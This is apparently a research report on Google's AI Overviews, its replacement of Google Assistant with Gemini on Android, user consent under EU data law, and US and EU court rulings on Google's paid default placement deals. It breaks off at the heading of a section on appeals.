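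Xu and colleagues have the most detailed evidence on accuracy. They split the overviews they had collected into 98,020 claims and checked each against the pages that the overview cited. The cited pages didn't support 11% of the claims. The pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and the text that the team retrieved didn't mention another 7.0%. If the team checked every overview it found, each contained about 13 claims on average, one or two of them unsupported.

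An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, and some of the 7.0% may reflect text that the team's software couldn't read. A false claim can also pass the test if it accurately repeats a bad page. The overviews cited more credible sites than the first page of ordinary results, although Aral, Li and Zuo had found the reverse with a cruder measure of credibility and a fixed set of queries. Citing credible sites didn't make the claims more faithful to their sources. Errors matter more on subjects such as baby care and pregnancy. Hu and colleagues' audit of searches on those subjects, cited by Chapekis and colleagues, found that overviews appeared on 84% of searches, gave inconsistent information and often lacked medical warnings.

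The links meant to protect readers from such errors probably do more to reassure them than to help them check. *The Rise of AI Search* describes a large experiment in which reference links raised people's trust in AI search results even when the links were wrong or invented. Pew's panelists followed a cited link on only 1% of visits.

### Who earns money from the page

US search advertising brought in $102.9 billion in 2024, nearly 40% of all US internet advertising revenue. Google has been building ads into AI Overviews, and by late 2025 it had extended these ads to more devices and countries, according to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan. Google also sells sponsored links around the overview, sometimes above it. Agarwal and Sen found that overviews had no effect on clicks on sponsored links, though they warn that they could have missed a small one.

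Many of the cited sites also depend on advertising, and they earn no ad revenue from readers who don't visit. Xu and colleagues found that at least 50.6% of the pages cited in overviews carried display ads. When Tom reads about Olmo in an overview without visiting the local paper's site, Google can still show him an ad but the paper can't. Papers also find subscribers among their sites' visitors, so a citation that nobody follows does little to bring in new ones.

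Google disputes that sites are losing much. MediaCat's *Publishers paying the price for Google’s metamorphosis* reports that Google called the Pew study flawed and says search still sends "billions of clicks to websites every day". That is surely true, given Google's share of the search market, but a daily total doesn't show how many clicks there would have been without the overviews. A better argument is that overviews lead people to search more, so that sites receive as many visits from a larger number of searches. In the experiment, the two groups searched about equally often, but two weeks may be too short to change habits built up over two years, so this part of Google's case remains open.

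Google has also argued that the remaining clicks are of higher quality, because people who click after reading an overview really want the page. In their experiment, Agarwal and Sen compared how long visitors stayed on a site and how often they left immediately, and found no difference between people who saw overviews and people who didn't.

### The right to refuse, and why few sites use it

Until 2026, a website could stay out of AI Overviews only by blocking Google's crawler, the program that collects pages for search, or by removing the text snippet from its listings. Blocking the crawler largely removed the site from search results, and removing the snippet lost it clicks. Blocking Google-Extended, a separate control, kept a site's content out of the training of Gemini models but not out of overviews. DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority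 (CMA) that giving up Google's crawling was "not commercially viable".

On 3 June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI search features without penalty in ordinary search. Publishers can also stop Google from using their content to fine-tune its models, and Google must attribute AI answers clearly and link to the sources. Google has nine months to comply fully and must report every six months, according to *英國要求Google提供AI Overviews獨立退出權限* (陳, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese outlet iThome. The CMA hoped that a real power to refuse would help publishers negotiate payment.

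Google went further than the order required and opened the setting to all websites worldwide on 31 August. The setting covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover together, and Google says using it does not affect a site's ranking. Liu then looked for sites that had opted out. Only a site's owner can see the setting, so the study counted a site as a possible opt-out if it kept its place in the ordinary results but no longer appeared among an overview's sources. One firm, Zyppy, had announced it was opting out for most of September, and its citations disappeared from the data in this way.

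Few other sites left AI overviews. After a week, overviews still cited more than 99.5% of 14,871 sites that block AI crawlers, the sites with the clearest record of refusing AI. By mid-November, the proportion of sites that ranked well but weren't cited hadn't risen. Sites that block Google-Extended were, if anything, cited slightly more often relative to sites that block nothing.

Liu concludes that most sites were not in the overviews against their will, but they may have stayed because opting out would gain them little. If the local paper opts out, Google can still write its answer about Olmo from a rival's review, and the reader still has less reason to click on anything. The paper would lose its citation and recover few of the lost visits. Agarwal and Sen found that links inside overviews produced only about 8% of all clicks, and they argue that a site is unlikely to get much traffic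 on a page with an overview whether it opts in or out. Sites might all be better off if they left together, even though each is worse off leaving alone. Choosing to stay under those conditions doesn't show that publishers are content with the terms.

The study covers only the first eleven weeks. Nearly two thirds of the sites that block Google-Extended do so through a ready-made list from the web company Cloudflare, which takes one click, so many owners may never have thought about AI overviews. Large publishers may also be holding the option back for licensing talks. Still, the result will disappoint anyone who expected the opt-out to change what content Google can use. If the aim is payment, Liu thinks the terms of use, including collective bargaining, are a more likely remedy.

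The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation on 9 December 2025. According to Liu, it is examining whether publishers could refuse to let Google use their work for AI Overviews. The worldwide setting now lets them refuse, so the main remaining issues may be past conduct and payment. In the US, a court dismissed lawsuits by the education company Chegg and the publisher Penske Media in 2026, and both have appealed.

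On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million under the Digital Markets Act on a different ground, self-preferencing, which means treating its own services better than rival ones on its search page. The services were shopping, hotels, transport and sports results, according to Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026), and Google had 60 days to end the practice. A week earlier, PPC Land had described the coming fine as also concerning Gemini's role in AI Overviews, but Xinhua's list doesn't include AI Overviews.

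The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) objects to Google's favoring its other designated platforms and "distinct services" in ranking. Extending that reasoning to AI answers would be difficult. A flight finder is easy to see as a service separate from a search engine, but it is hard to say whether an AI Overview is also a separate service or just the form that search results now take. If it is separate, placing it above everyone else's pages would be a problem in itself; otherwise, regulators would be left to examine what it recommends.

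### Assistant neutrality

The rules so far protect websites. Anita Srinivasan, a member of the 2026 master's class in law writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, focuses on the assistant instead. She argues that neutrality principles developed for search lose their force once an assistant writes the answer, because the ranking of links then matters less than which assistant answers first and how it builds and attributes the answer. The US court that ruled on Google's search monopoly dealt with default contracts and data, but not with the answers themselves.

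She proposes four duties under the name "assistant neutrality":

- No contract may tie a phone's button or wake word to a single assistant. Phone makers can still set a default, but users must be able to change it easily.
- An assistant that writes an answer must disclose what it relied on, with links where feasible.
- Rival assistants must be able to buy access to search indexes and important datasets on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.
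- An independent body must publish a few measures, such as how many distribution deals are non-exclusive and how often answers name their sources.

The legal basis would be Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair methods of competition. The FTC closed an inquiry into bias in Google's search results in 2013 without imposing any general duty of neutrality. In 2022 it issued a policy statement adopting a broader reading of Section 5 that reaches conduct at an early stage, before it has done measurable harm to competition. Srinivasan relies on this reading, but a court could disagree with it, because a policy statement only describes how the agency understands the law.

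The EU has already imposed something close to the third duty. A decision of 16 July 2026 requires Google to share anonymized data on searches and clicks with rival search engines, including chatbots that offer search, from January 2027. Prices must roughly follow costs, and recipients may not use the data to train general-purpose models. Google objects that sharing the data would expose people's private searches to unfamiliar companies without adequate anonymization, PPC Land reports. The order does not cover the licensed datasets that Srinivasan also has in mind.

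An obvious objection to replacing search results with written answers is that an answer can't be neutral in the way a list can. If a user asks where to eat, a list can show ten restaurants. An answer names two or three and gives reasons, and someone or something had to choose them. Even an honest answer has to leave out most of the town's restaurants.

Lists of search results also favor some businesses over others. Google ranks the results, most people look only at the top, and the European Commission has just fined Google over who appears there. But unlike an AI answer, a list still shows the businesses that rank low. A user can scroll down to the seventh restaurant, and a competitor can show a regulator that it came seventh. When an AI answer omits a restaurant, the user has no reason to know that it exists.

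Despite its name, Srinivasan's proposal asks for a neutral choice between assistants rather than neutral answers, so it partly avoids the objection. She says it would not re-rank results or dictate layouts. Tom could put the same question to a second assistant. This helps only if people switch, and the second answer may draw on much the same pages as the first.

The disclosure duty is the weakest of the four. AI Overviews already link to their sources, so Google would score well on the proposed measure of how often answers name them. Yet the overviews still cut clicks by about 40% and make one or two unsupported claims each. A list of sources also doesn't show what the assistant passed over. If links make people trust wrong answers, a duty to add more of them could do some harm.

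A narrower rule might work better, such as a ban on assistants favoring their owners' services and paying partners. Regulators could test for this without deciding what a neutral answer is. They could ask an assistant thousands of questions about hotels or restaurants, as Xu and colleagues did with trending searches, and compare how often it recommends businesses that pay its owner with how often it recommends similar ones that don't. This would catch a commercial bias that no single user could see. It wouldn't help a newspaper whose review the assistant had read, because even an answer that treats every restaurant fairly can leave users with no reason to open the paper.

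## Google's replacement of Google Assistant with Gemini on Android

Srinivasan's proposal would let people choose freely between assistants, but they could not choose one that its maker had withdrawn. Google Assistant had responded to "Hey Google" on Android phones for about a decade. In September 2026, Google began replacing it with Gemini on those phones, whether or not their owners wanted the change.

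### From announcement to removal

In *The Assistant experience on mobile is upgrading to Gemini* (Marquardt, 2025), published on 14 March 2025, Google announced that most mobile devices would lose Assistant later that year and said that millions of people had already switched to Gemini. Google had begun cutting back Assistant by January 2024, when it dropped a long list of functions that it considered underused, including payments and reservations by voice, according to PPC Land (2025).

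On 20 December 2025, eleven days before the deadline, Google postponed Assistant's removal into 2026, saying only that it wanted a "seamless transition". *Google's no longer going to force everyone off Assistant* (Android Authority, 2025) suggested that Gemini might still need some fine-tuning. *Google finally reveals exactly when your Android phone will lose Google Assistant* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google at one point said it would keep Assistant until March 2026.

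In early August 2026, Google emailed users the final date. It would start removing Assistant on 4 September, the removal might take a few weeks, and users could not switch back afterwards. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Assistant Shutting Down On Mobile Devices On September 4* (2026) reproduces the email. Li (2026) noted in *Google Assistant shutting down on Android and Wear OS in September* that the Gemini app still had a "Switch to Google Assistant" menu entry when the email went out. By 28 September, Li described the removal as widespread. A day later, Simons (2026), in *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini*, could not find the menu entry on phones from Samsung, POCO and vivo, all with a test version of the Google app.

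Gemini also replaced Assistant on devices that depend on the phone: Wear OS watches, compatible headphones, and cars that run Android Auto from the phone. Cars with Google's software built in kept Assistant. PPC Land reported that Google replaced Assistant on smart speakers and displays on 1 October 2025, but in the August 2026 email Google still described this as a separate plan, and Simons wrote that these devices still supported Assistant. Google may have started that change in 2025 without finishing it.

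Phones that can't run Gemini, or are in countries where it isn't available, keep Assistant for now, while owners of the latest Pixel can't get it back. Google's *Introducing Gemini, your new personal AI assistant* sets the minimum at 2 GB of memory and Android 9 (PPC Land gives Android 10) and excludes Android Go, the version for very cheap phones.

### What people gained and lost

"Hey Google" and the power button still work, but they now open Gemini instead of Assistant. Assistant mostly matched requests to predefined commands. Gemini passes each request to a generative model, which interprets it and then writes a reply or calls a function on the phone. This makes Gemini better at loosely worded requests, follow-up questions and questions about what is on the screen. Google acknowledges on its comparison page that simple requests may take longer than they did with Assistant, and that Gemini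 "might not always get it right".

Google reports that people were more successful with Gemini in side-by-side tests, but it gives no figures and doesn't describe the tasks. On a help page for drivers, Google promised that Gemini would "understand the same commands as Google Assistant". People who had stayed with Assistant disagreed, in complaints Schoon collected in August 2026 for *Why are you still using Google Assistant on Android?* They said Gemini confused contact names, did not support codes for locks and garage doors, had problems with music services, controlled smart home devices slowly or inconsistently, and treated some commands as web searches. Simons adds that Gemini has none of Assistant's offline commands. Reddit comments were almost universally negative, according to TechRadar's *'This will be my last Pixel'*, and some people said they might stop buying Android phones.

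These complaints are good evidence that particular functions were worse, but poor evidence of how many people were worse off. Schoon writes that by August the vast majority of users had already moved to Gemini, either by buying a phone that came with it or by accepting one of the constant prompts to upgrade. Those still using Assistant had turned the prompts down, so they were bound to like Gemini less than most people do.

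The removal is also hard to defend as a benefit to users, because anyone who thought Gemini was better could already have it. The removal mainly affected people who had declined it. Google could reasonably argue that it should not have to maintain two assistants forever, and an unmaintained assistant gets worse anyway. But that argument is about Google's costs, and the company instead told users that Gemini would be "even more capable and helpful".

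Two Android Authority reader polls give limited evidence of what Android users think about Gemini replacing Assistant. *Survey shows many of you are using Gemini as a search replacement* (2026) reports that 74% of nearly 6,000 respondents used Gemini on Android in some way, while 26% said they "ignore" it. Two months later, the site asked about Gemini Intelligence, a newer group of Android features that includes carrying out tasks in apps. *Majority of Android users aren't sold on Gemini Intelligence, survey reveals* reports that more than 55% of over 5,000 respondents were not impressed or not interested, another 25% were undecided, and fewer than 20% were keen. Readers of an Android news site who choose to vote are not typical phone owners, and neither poll asked whether Google should remove Assistant.

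### What a user could refuse

Until September 2026, the easiest way to refuse Gemini was to switch back to Assistant, and the main drawback was seeing the prompts again; all the remaining options have bigger drawbacks.

Users can choose another company's assistant in the default apps settings, but it doesn't get the same access to the phone as Gemini. The setting shows "Google" for both Google Assistant and Gemini, so it was never much use for choosing between them, and a user who checked it before and after Assistant's removal would have seen no difference.

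Choosing "None" as the default assistant stops the power button from opening any assistant, but it also ends hands-free help. Users can instead keep Gemini and turn off "Hey Google", lock screen access and the power button shortcut. They then have to unlock the phone and open the app each time. Deleting the Gemini app does not remove the assistant, because Gemini runs inside the Google app.

Gemini can receive some of a user's Assistant history without all of their restrictions. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) states that Google may import up to 90 days of an adult's past requests to Assistant to call or message people, so that Gemini can pick the right contact. Google also warns that Assistant's settings, including those for the lock screen, don't apply to the apps connected to Gemini. A user who had stopped Assistant from sending messages while their phone was locked would need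 to find the equivalent setting in Gemini and change it again, though Gemini might already have data on whom they text most.

Google's Keep Activity setting, formerly called Gemini Apps Activity, saves a person's conversations with Gemini to their Google account. It is on by default for adults. While it is on, Google uses the conversations to train its models and has people review some of them. Google keeps conversations for 18 months unless the user changes the period, but it keeps reviewed conversations for up to three years, even if the user deletes their history.

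Turning the setting off stops the training, but it also disconnects Gemini from Gmail, Google Calendar, Maps, Photos, YouTube, Spotify and Google Home, according to Google. Someone who wants Gemini to turn off the lights through Google Home has to let Google save the request and learn from it. Saving a conversation so that Gemini can look something up in a calendar is a different purpose from training a model on it, and Google could have offered a separate switch for each. It already does this for voice recordings and for video from Gemini Live, its spoken conversation mode, using them to improve its services only if the user ticks a box.

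### Gemini's access to Phone, Messages and WhatsApp

Before July 2025, turning off Gemini Apps Activity also stopped Gemini from making calls, sending texts or WhatsApp messages, and using Utilities, a group of functions that sets timers, opens apps and controls the phone's settings. On 7 July 2025 Google began letting Gemini do all of this "whether your Gemini Apps Activity is on or off", according to its email to users.

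Many recipients took this to mean that Google was overriding their refusal. The email told people they could turn the features off but didn't explain where, and Android Authority's *You're not alone* (2025) found that the link led to a general privacy page. Google then told the site that "this update is good for users" because they could now make calls and set timers without Google saving their activity. 9to5Google's *No, Gemini is not making a 'concerning' privacy change* agreed, since people who did not want Google to keep their conversations could at last use Gemini as a basic assistant.

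Steffen Gross, a German privacy lawyer cited by PPC Land, objected that users who had disabled Gemini Apps Activity found the permissions active again without any notification. Google did email at least some users. 9to5Google reported that people who had switched off the connection to each app kept it off. But people who had relied on the activity setting to keep Gemini out of their messages found that it no longer did so, and they had to switch off each app's connection instead. Gross has a good point about this second group, though nothing suggests that Gemini read their messages without a request.

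Even when users turned the setting off, Google saved their conversations for up to 72 hours to answer them, handle feedback and keep the service safe. In 2025 Google also said that with the setting off, "Gemini chats are not being reviewed or used to improve our AI models". According to its October 2026 notice, Google doesn't train on these conversations, but it still uses them to "protect Google, our users and the public", with some help from human reviewers. Either the practice changed or the earlier statement referred only to review for improving the models. When users send feedback, Google receives the last 24 hours of their conversations, including any files or emails in them. It can use this material to develop its products and keep it for up to three years.

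Google does ask first for some other features. In May 2026 it announced that Gemini could fill in forms with information from a person's connected apps, and it called the connection "strictly opt-in" (Brooks, 2026, *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence*). People who decline keep the ordinary form filling they had before. People who declined Gemini as their assistant could also keep what they had, but only until Google removed Assistant.

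### What valid consent requires in the EU

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. Three of the six possible bases are relevant here: consent, the need to use the data to perform a contract with the person, and a legitimate interest that the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh.

Article 4 defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of what someone wants, through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Article 7 requires the company to be able to prove consent and to make withdrawing it as easy as giving it. In the 2019 Planet49 case, about cookies on a lottery website, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a box ticked in advance does not count as consent.

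If Google had relied on consent for the July 2025 change, it would have failed this test. The change applied even to people who ignored the email, and ignoring an email is no more an affirmative action than leaving a ticked box alone. The email was also too vague to inform people properly. The change does better on the other two conditions. Each app has its own switch, so a choice can be specific. People are also fairly free to refuse, since turning off the switch for WhatsApp only stops them from using WhatsApp through Gemini.

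In its notice, Google cites consent as its legal basis only for certain features, such as recognizing a person's voice, remembering past conversations and using recordings to improve its services. It cites its contract with the user as the basis for answering requests, and legitimate interests as the basis for improving products and training models.

The contract argument is strong for the request itself, since Gemini can't text Maya for Tom without her number, but it is weaker for the import of old Assistant requests. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about Meta that processing must be objectively indispensable to the service, not just useful. Three months of Tom's requests might help Gemini pick the right Maya, but it could ask him which one he means. The Digital Markets Act separately requires Google to get consent before it combines personal data from its designated platforms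 with data from its other services. This may be why Google says the import happens only "in some regions".

Training on conversations is harder to judge. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in December 2024 that companies can in principle develop AI models on the basis of legitimate interests. They must show that they need the data, and must weigh their interest against people's rights, taking into account what people could reasonably expect. The option to turn off Keep Activity strengthens Google's case, but it would do so more if turning it off did not also disconnect the user's calendar and lights.

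When a user asks Gemini to summarize a message, Google relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for processing what the sender wrote. The sender isn't a party to the user's contract with Google and isn't asked for consent.

A second EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires consent to read information stored on someone's phone, unless reading it is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. In October 2026 the French data protection authority fined two companies in a retail group a total of €7 million because their app used a tracker without consent, according to a digest by the law firm Gibson Dunn. Gemini's mobile apps collect contacts, call and message logs, and information about which apps are installed. Looking up a contact to make a call the user has asked for probably falls within the exception, but collecting a list of apps when the user hasn't requested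 anything probably doesn't.

Gemini uses the permissions of the Google app, which many people will have granted years ago, before Gemini existed. Google could answer that Android asks people before an app can see their contacts, but it's doubtful that permission given for voice search or Assistant is specific enough to cover a generative model.

Data protection law governs what Google does with people's information, but it doesn't give anyone a right to keep Assistant. Google can withdraw a product without anybody's consent.

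### The lawsuit over Gemini in Gmail

A US lawsuit challenged a similar default in Gmail, Google Chat and Google Meet, though not on Android. Two users said that Google had first asked people to opt in to Gemini in these services, then turned it on for everyone who did not disable it. On 7 July 2026 Judge Noel Wise, of the federal court in San Jose, dismissed the case because the users had not shown that Gemini had harmed them, according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026). They had described what Gemini could read but had not identified any of their own data that it had read.

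The ruling therefore did not decide whether a default can count as consent. It also leaves email users in a difficult position, because they have no obvious way to find out what a model has processed. Wen, a lawyer at a firm that defends companies in such cases, expects the reasoning to matter in the growing number of privacy claims about AI. According to Wen, the judge refused an order against Google because the users could remove any future risk by turning the feature off. In the US, then, an off switch can defeat a complaint about a default, whereas under the GDPR silence is not consent even if users can turn the feature off.

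Gmail users filed an amended complaint in August accusing Google of turning on the Gemini integration while presenting it as opt-in, according to MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026).

### Why a billion users don't show a preference

The clearest sign of Google's gain from the change is the growth in Gemini's users. PPC Land reports that the Gemini app had 450 million monthly users in July 2025 and 650 million that October. In October 2026 Alphabet said that the app had passed 1 billion. Google says that it does not use Gemini conversations to show ads, so for now it benefits mostly from people's habit of using Gemini and, where Keep Activity is on, from their data.

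PPC Land attributes part of Gemini's growth in 2025 to forced integration, because Google had begun sending Assistant requests to Gemini on phones that had both. That is plausible, but a very popular image editor that Google added to Gemini in August 2025 also attracted users. The final removal of Assistant probably explains little of the growth to 1 billion, since most users had already switched by then.

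Monthly user totals can't separate these causes because they count very different people the same way. Someone who pays for Gemini and uses it all day counts once, and so, presumably, does someone who held the power button in October, got Gemini instead of Assistant, and set a timer. Even people who say they prefer Gemini may do so because it is already on their phones. In another Android Authority poll, 71.5% of more than 2,000 voters chose Gemini over ChatGPT. The site's article linked the result to readers' use of AI on their phones, and its writer used ChatGPT on a computer and Gemini on Android "for convenience".

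Default placement affects what people use, and the US court cases over Google's payments for it examined that effect in detail. The size of the effect for Gemini is unknown. Google could make it easier to estimate by publishing how many people open the app themselves and how many only use the button or the wake word. Figures for the iPhone would be especially useful, because iPhone owners have to download the Gemini app.

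## Court rulings on Google's default placement deals

Nobody outside Google knows how much Gemini gains from being preinstalled on phones. But Google's search engine has had the same advantage for well over a decade, and Google has paid other companies for it. Courts in the US and the EU have ruled on how Google secured it, and economists have tested what people do when someone pays or prompts them to try another search engine.

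### How Google buys a default

Most people search through a browser such as Apple's Safari or a search box on the home screen, and both come with a search engine already set. Google's main partners in the contracts behind these settings are the browser makers Apple and Mozilla, phone makers such as Samsung and Motorola, and carriers such as Verizon and AT&T, according to the California Lawyers Association. Google usually pays them a revenue share, a percentage of what it earns from ads on searches made through the default. These payments came to more than $26 billion in 2021, nearly four times Google's other search-specific costs combined, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024). In return, partners set Google as the default and agreed not to preload any other general search engine.

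An example with invented figures shows why a search company would pay so much for default placement. A phone maker sells 10 million phones. The leading search engine earns $40 a year in advertising from each user, and a smaller rival earns $25 because fewer advertisers compete for its space. Sixty percent of owners never change the default. Of the 40% who choose for themselves, four in five pick the leader.

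If the leader is the default, it gets the 6 million people who never switch and the 3.2 million who choose it. If the rival is the default, the leader gets only the 3.2 million. At $40 a person, the default is therefore worth $240 million a year to the leader, compared with $150 million to the rival. The leader can offer $160 million, which the rival can't match without losing money, and still come out $80 million ahead.

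The value of a default is the number of phones, times the share of owners who never switch, times the revenue per user. The calculation excludes people who choose for themselves because they make the same choice whatever the default is. If only 20% of owners never switched, the default would be worth $80 million to the leader instead of $240 million.

A large payment doesn't prove that the default overrides most people's preferences, though. If four in five of the passive owners would have picked the leader anyway, only 1.2 million people are using a search engine they wouldn't have chosen. The leader still has to pay for all 6 million, because the rival would get them all if it bought the default.

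### What the US court found in 2024

The US Department of Justice and nearly every state sued Google in 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads sold alongside it. Google handled nearly 90% of US searches in 2020, and Microsoft's Bing, in second place, handled about 6%. On mobile devices, Google's share was almost 95%.

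Mehta accepted that Google had the best search engine in the industry and had earned people's trust. He also found that many people stay with the default, which brought Google billions of searches a day. Google used the data from those searches to improve its results, while the contracts kept the searches away from rivals. With no serious competitor, Google could charge more for text ads than it could have in a competitive market.

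Google's own forecasts suggest that the default matters a lot on phones. In 2020 the company projected that it would lose 60–80% of its searches on iPhones and iPads if Apple replaced it as the default in Safari. This was only an estimate, but Google had a lot to lose and so had good reason to get it right.

### Paying people to try Bing

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues ran a field experiment to find out why people stay with Google (*Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, 2026). In spring 2024 they recruited US desktop users, who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for two months. The results cover the 1,461 people who kept it installed. About 96% of the participants mainly used Google, and the team randomly assigned these Google users to four groups.

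| Group | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Read how to change bookmarks | Bing's share of searches stayed at about 1% |
| Active Choice | Pick a default search engine and set it, with guidance | 1.2% chose Bing |
| Default Change | Use Bing for two days for $10, with no later reminder | 81% accepted; Bing still had 40% of the group's searches after four weeks |
| Switch Bonus | Use Bing for two weeks for $1, $10 or $25, then pick a default | Bing had 31%, 64% or 74% of searches during the paid weeks, and 22% across the group at the end |

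The Active Choice result is evidence against the idea that Google leads because people don't bother to change a setting. Almost all of the participants kept Google even with the setting open in front of them.

Inertia matters when nobody asks people to choose. After the two paid days, people in the Default Change group had to remember to switch back, and many didn't. At the end, 42% of those still using Bing said they had forgotten to switch or that it was too much effort, while 38% said they wanted to keep Bing. Allcott and colleagues estimate that about a third of users never pay attention to the setting, but that the effort of changing it is negligible for those who do.

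Unfamiliarity has a larger effect. Of the people who accepted money to use Bing for two weeks and then had to choose, 33% kept it. People who accepted probably already disliked Bing less, so comparing whole groups is fairer. In the last week, Bing had 22% of searches in the Switch Bonus group and 2.5% in the Active Choice group. Two thirds of those who kept Bing said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. Trying Google did not change Bing users' minds in the same way, presumably because they already knew Google.

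Many people also prefer Google. In the initial survey, 61% of its users rated it "a lot better" than Bing, and about a quarter of searches stayed with Google even with a $25 payment to switch. But many other users have only a weak preference, since a $1 payment moved almost a third of searches for two weeks.

Reason's *Federal Court Rules That Google Illegally Maintained a Monopoly* also argues that people really prefer Google, since it has 80% of searches even on Windows computers, where Microsoft's Edge and Bing are the defaults. But some of those searches come from people who installed Chrome and got Google search with it. In the experiment, nearly everyone on Chrome used Google, while about three quarters of the small group on Edge used Bing. The Active Choice group is much better evidence that people prefer Google, at least until they have tried something else.

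### A different remedy for each cause

Allcott and colleagues used their results to simulate several remedies. They predict that a choice screen in Chrome would raise Bing's market share by only 1.3 percentage points, which suggests that inertia isn't the main problem. If people don't know the alternatives, they need to use one for a while. In the simulations, making Bing the default in every browser and showing a choice screen some time later would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users about as well off as before. Without the later choice screen, Bing's share would rise by 39 points, but the team estimates that this would cost users $73 per person per year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would be stuck with Bing.

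Orders that make Google share its search data rest on the reasoning that where people really do prefer Google, a rival has to get better. The team estimates that access to Google's data would raise the click-through rate on Bing's results from 23.5% to 24.8%, but considers this estimate speculative. The estimate is also specific to Bing, which already has a lot of data. Because the gains shrink as a search engine collects more, a small newcomer might benefit more. Even large changes in quality moved few people. When the browser extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results, people rated Bing lower, but its market share fell by only 3.4 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

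The participants were paid survey takers, who may respond more than most people to a $10 offer. Several of the researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, though one had consulted for Google. The bigger limitation for this report is that the study covered only desktop computers, and changing a default may be harder on a phone.

In *Competition by Design*, Kandula, Cohney and Mayer (2026) describe an experiment to fill that gap. They change people's default search engine on iPhones through Apple's Shortcuts app, then read their Safari history. Some participants choose from a list that includes Google, some from a list with Google last, and some from a list without Google. The researchers were still collecting data when they described the design.

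### The September 2025 remedies

On 2 September 2025 Mehta decided what Google had to change. The government had asked for the sale of Chrome and a ban on paying for defaults, and Mehta refused both. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Google may keep paying partners, but its contracts for Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app may not:

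- make a license for the Play Store, Android's main app store, or any other Google app depend on placing one of these four products;
- make revenue share for placing one Google app depend on placing another;
- make revenue share depend on keeping a product in place for more than a year;
- stop a partner from also offering a rival search engine, browser or generative AI product.

Google must also share some of its search data with qualified competitors and sell them search results and ads while they build their own systems. The judgment lasts six years. Mehta rejected choice screens because courts should avoid dictating product design and nobody had shown that the screens improve competition between search engines.

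The ban includes the Gemini app, although generative AI hardly featured in the original trial. At the remedies hearing, the government's first witness described AI chatbots as a new competitive threat to search. Mehta said that phase was as much about keeping Google's dominance out of generative AI as about competition in search, and Google had accepted that a ban on exclusive contracts should cover Gemini.

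In April 2025 Peter Fitzgerald, a Google vice president responsible for partnerships with device makers, testified that the company had begun paying Samsung in January to preinstall Gemini on its phones. The contract was to run for at least two years and gave Samsung a fixed monthly payment for each device, plus a share of the Gemini app's advertising revenue. The total remained confidential, but Gemini had little or no advertising at the time, so most of the money presumably came from the fixed payments.

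Google agreed to pay Samsung to preinstall Gemini five months after Judge Mehta ruled Google's search contracts illegal, but his ruling condemned exclusive contracts, not payment as such. Under the 2025 remedies, Google can still pay Samsung to preinstall Gemini. It can't require Samsung to leave out ChatGPT, or withhold Samsung's share of search revenue if Samsung drops Gemini. Samsung's customers had no part in the deal, and those who found Gemini on a new Galaxy phone couldn't tell whether Samsung had chosen it for its quality or for the money.

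The ruling does much less about what Google does with its own software. Mehta refused to ban self-preferencing, finding no legal or factual basis for it. Nothing in the bans on exclusive contracts stops Google from making Gemini the default on its own Pixel phones, from replacing Google Assistant with Gemini through an update to the Google app, or from reserving parts of Android for Gemini. (Google's contract to supply a model for Siri AI is a separate matter, since Apple puts its own assistant in front of the user.)

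### Cheaper phones or excluded rivals

Mehta allowed the payments to continue mainly because he found that ending them would almost certainly cause "substantial—in some cases, crippling" harm to distribution partners, related markets and consumers. The Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* lists the possible harms as the loss of small browsers such as Mozilla's, a weaker Android and more expensive phones.

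The price argument is reasonable but limited. In the invented example, the leader's $160 million is $16 per phone. Makers of cheap Android phones compete hard on price and would probably pass some of that on to buyers. Apple has less reason to do so, because it sells expensive phones and has no direct competitor on iOS.

The money Google pays for default placement appears to come partly from advertisers. Judge Mehta found that Google charged them more than a competitive market would allow, and they presumably pass some of that cost on to their customers. Revenue sharing also gives phone makers a reason to keep people on Google, since they lose income whenever a customer switches to a rival. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy center, reports concern that Google will keep using its monopoly profits to outbid competitors. For example, if a rival can't profitably offer more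 than $150 million this year, holding the auction again next year doesn't change that.

A ban could also give Google a windfall. Eugene Kimmelman, a former Justice Department official, criticizes Mehta for leaving in place the payments at the center of the case, but notes that the judge worried about this. Suppose that in the example a ban came with a choice screen, and that the passive owners chose as the others do. The leader would drop from 9.2 million users to 8 million and lose $48 million in revenue, but it would save the $160 million payment, leaving it $112 million a year better off. The phone maker would lose everything it had received. Something like this seems quite likely in search, at least at first, because so few people in the Active Choice group chose Bing.

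Lower phone prices are a reason to let Google pay for default placement, but a poor reason to let it demand exclusivity in return. The ruling allows the payments and bars the exclusivity. In search this probably won't change who holds the default, though partners can now offer a rival alongside Google. The one-year limit on default deals may matter more for assistants. OpenAI and similar companies can spend investors' money on distribution for a while without earning it back from advertising the same year, so they could plausibly outbid Google, which a small search engine can't do.

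Mehta said that he was prepared to reconsider a payment ban if the other remedies didn't restore competition.

### The appeals

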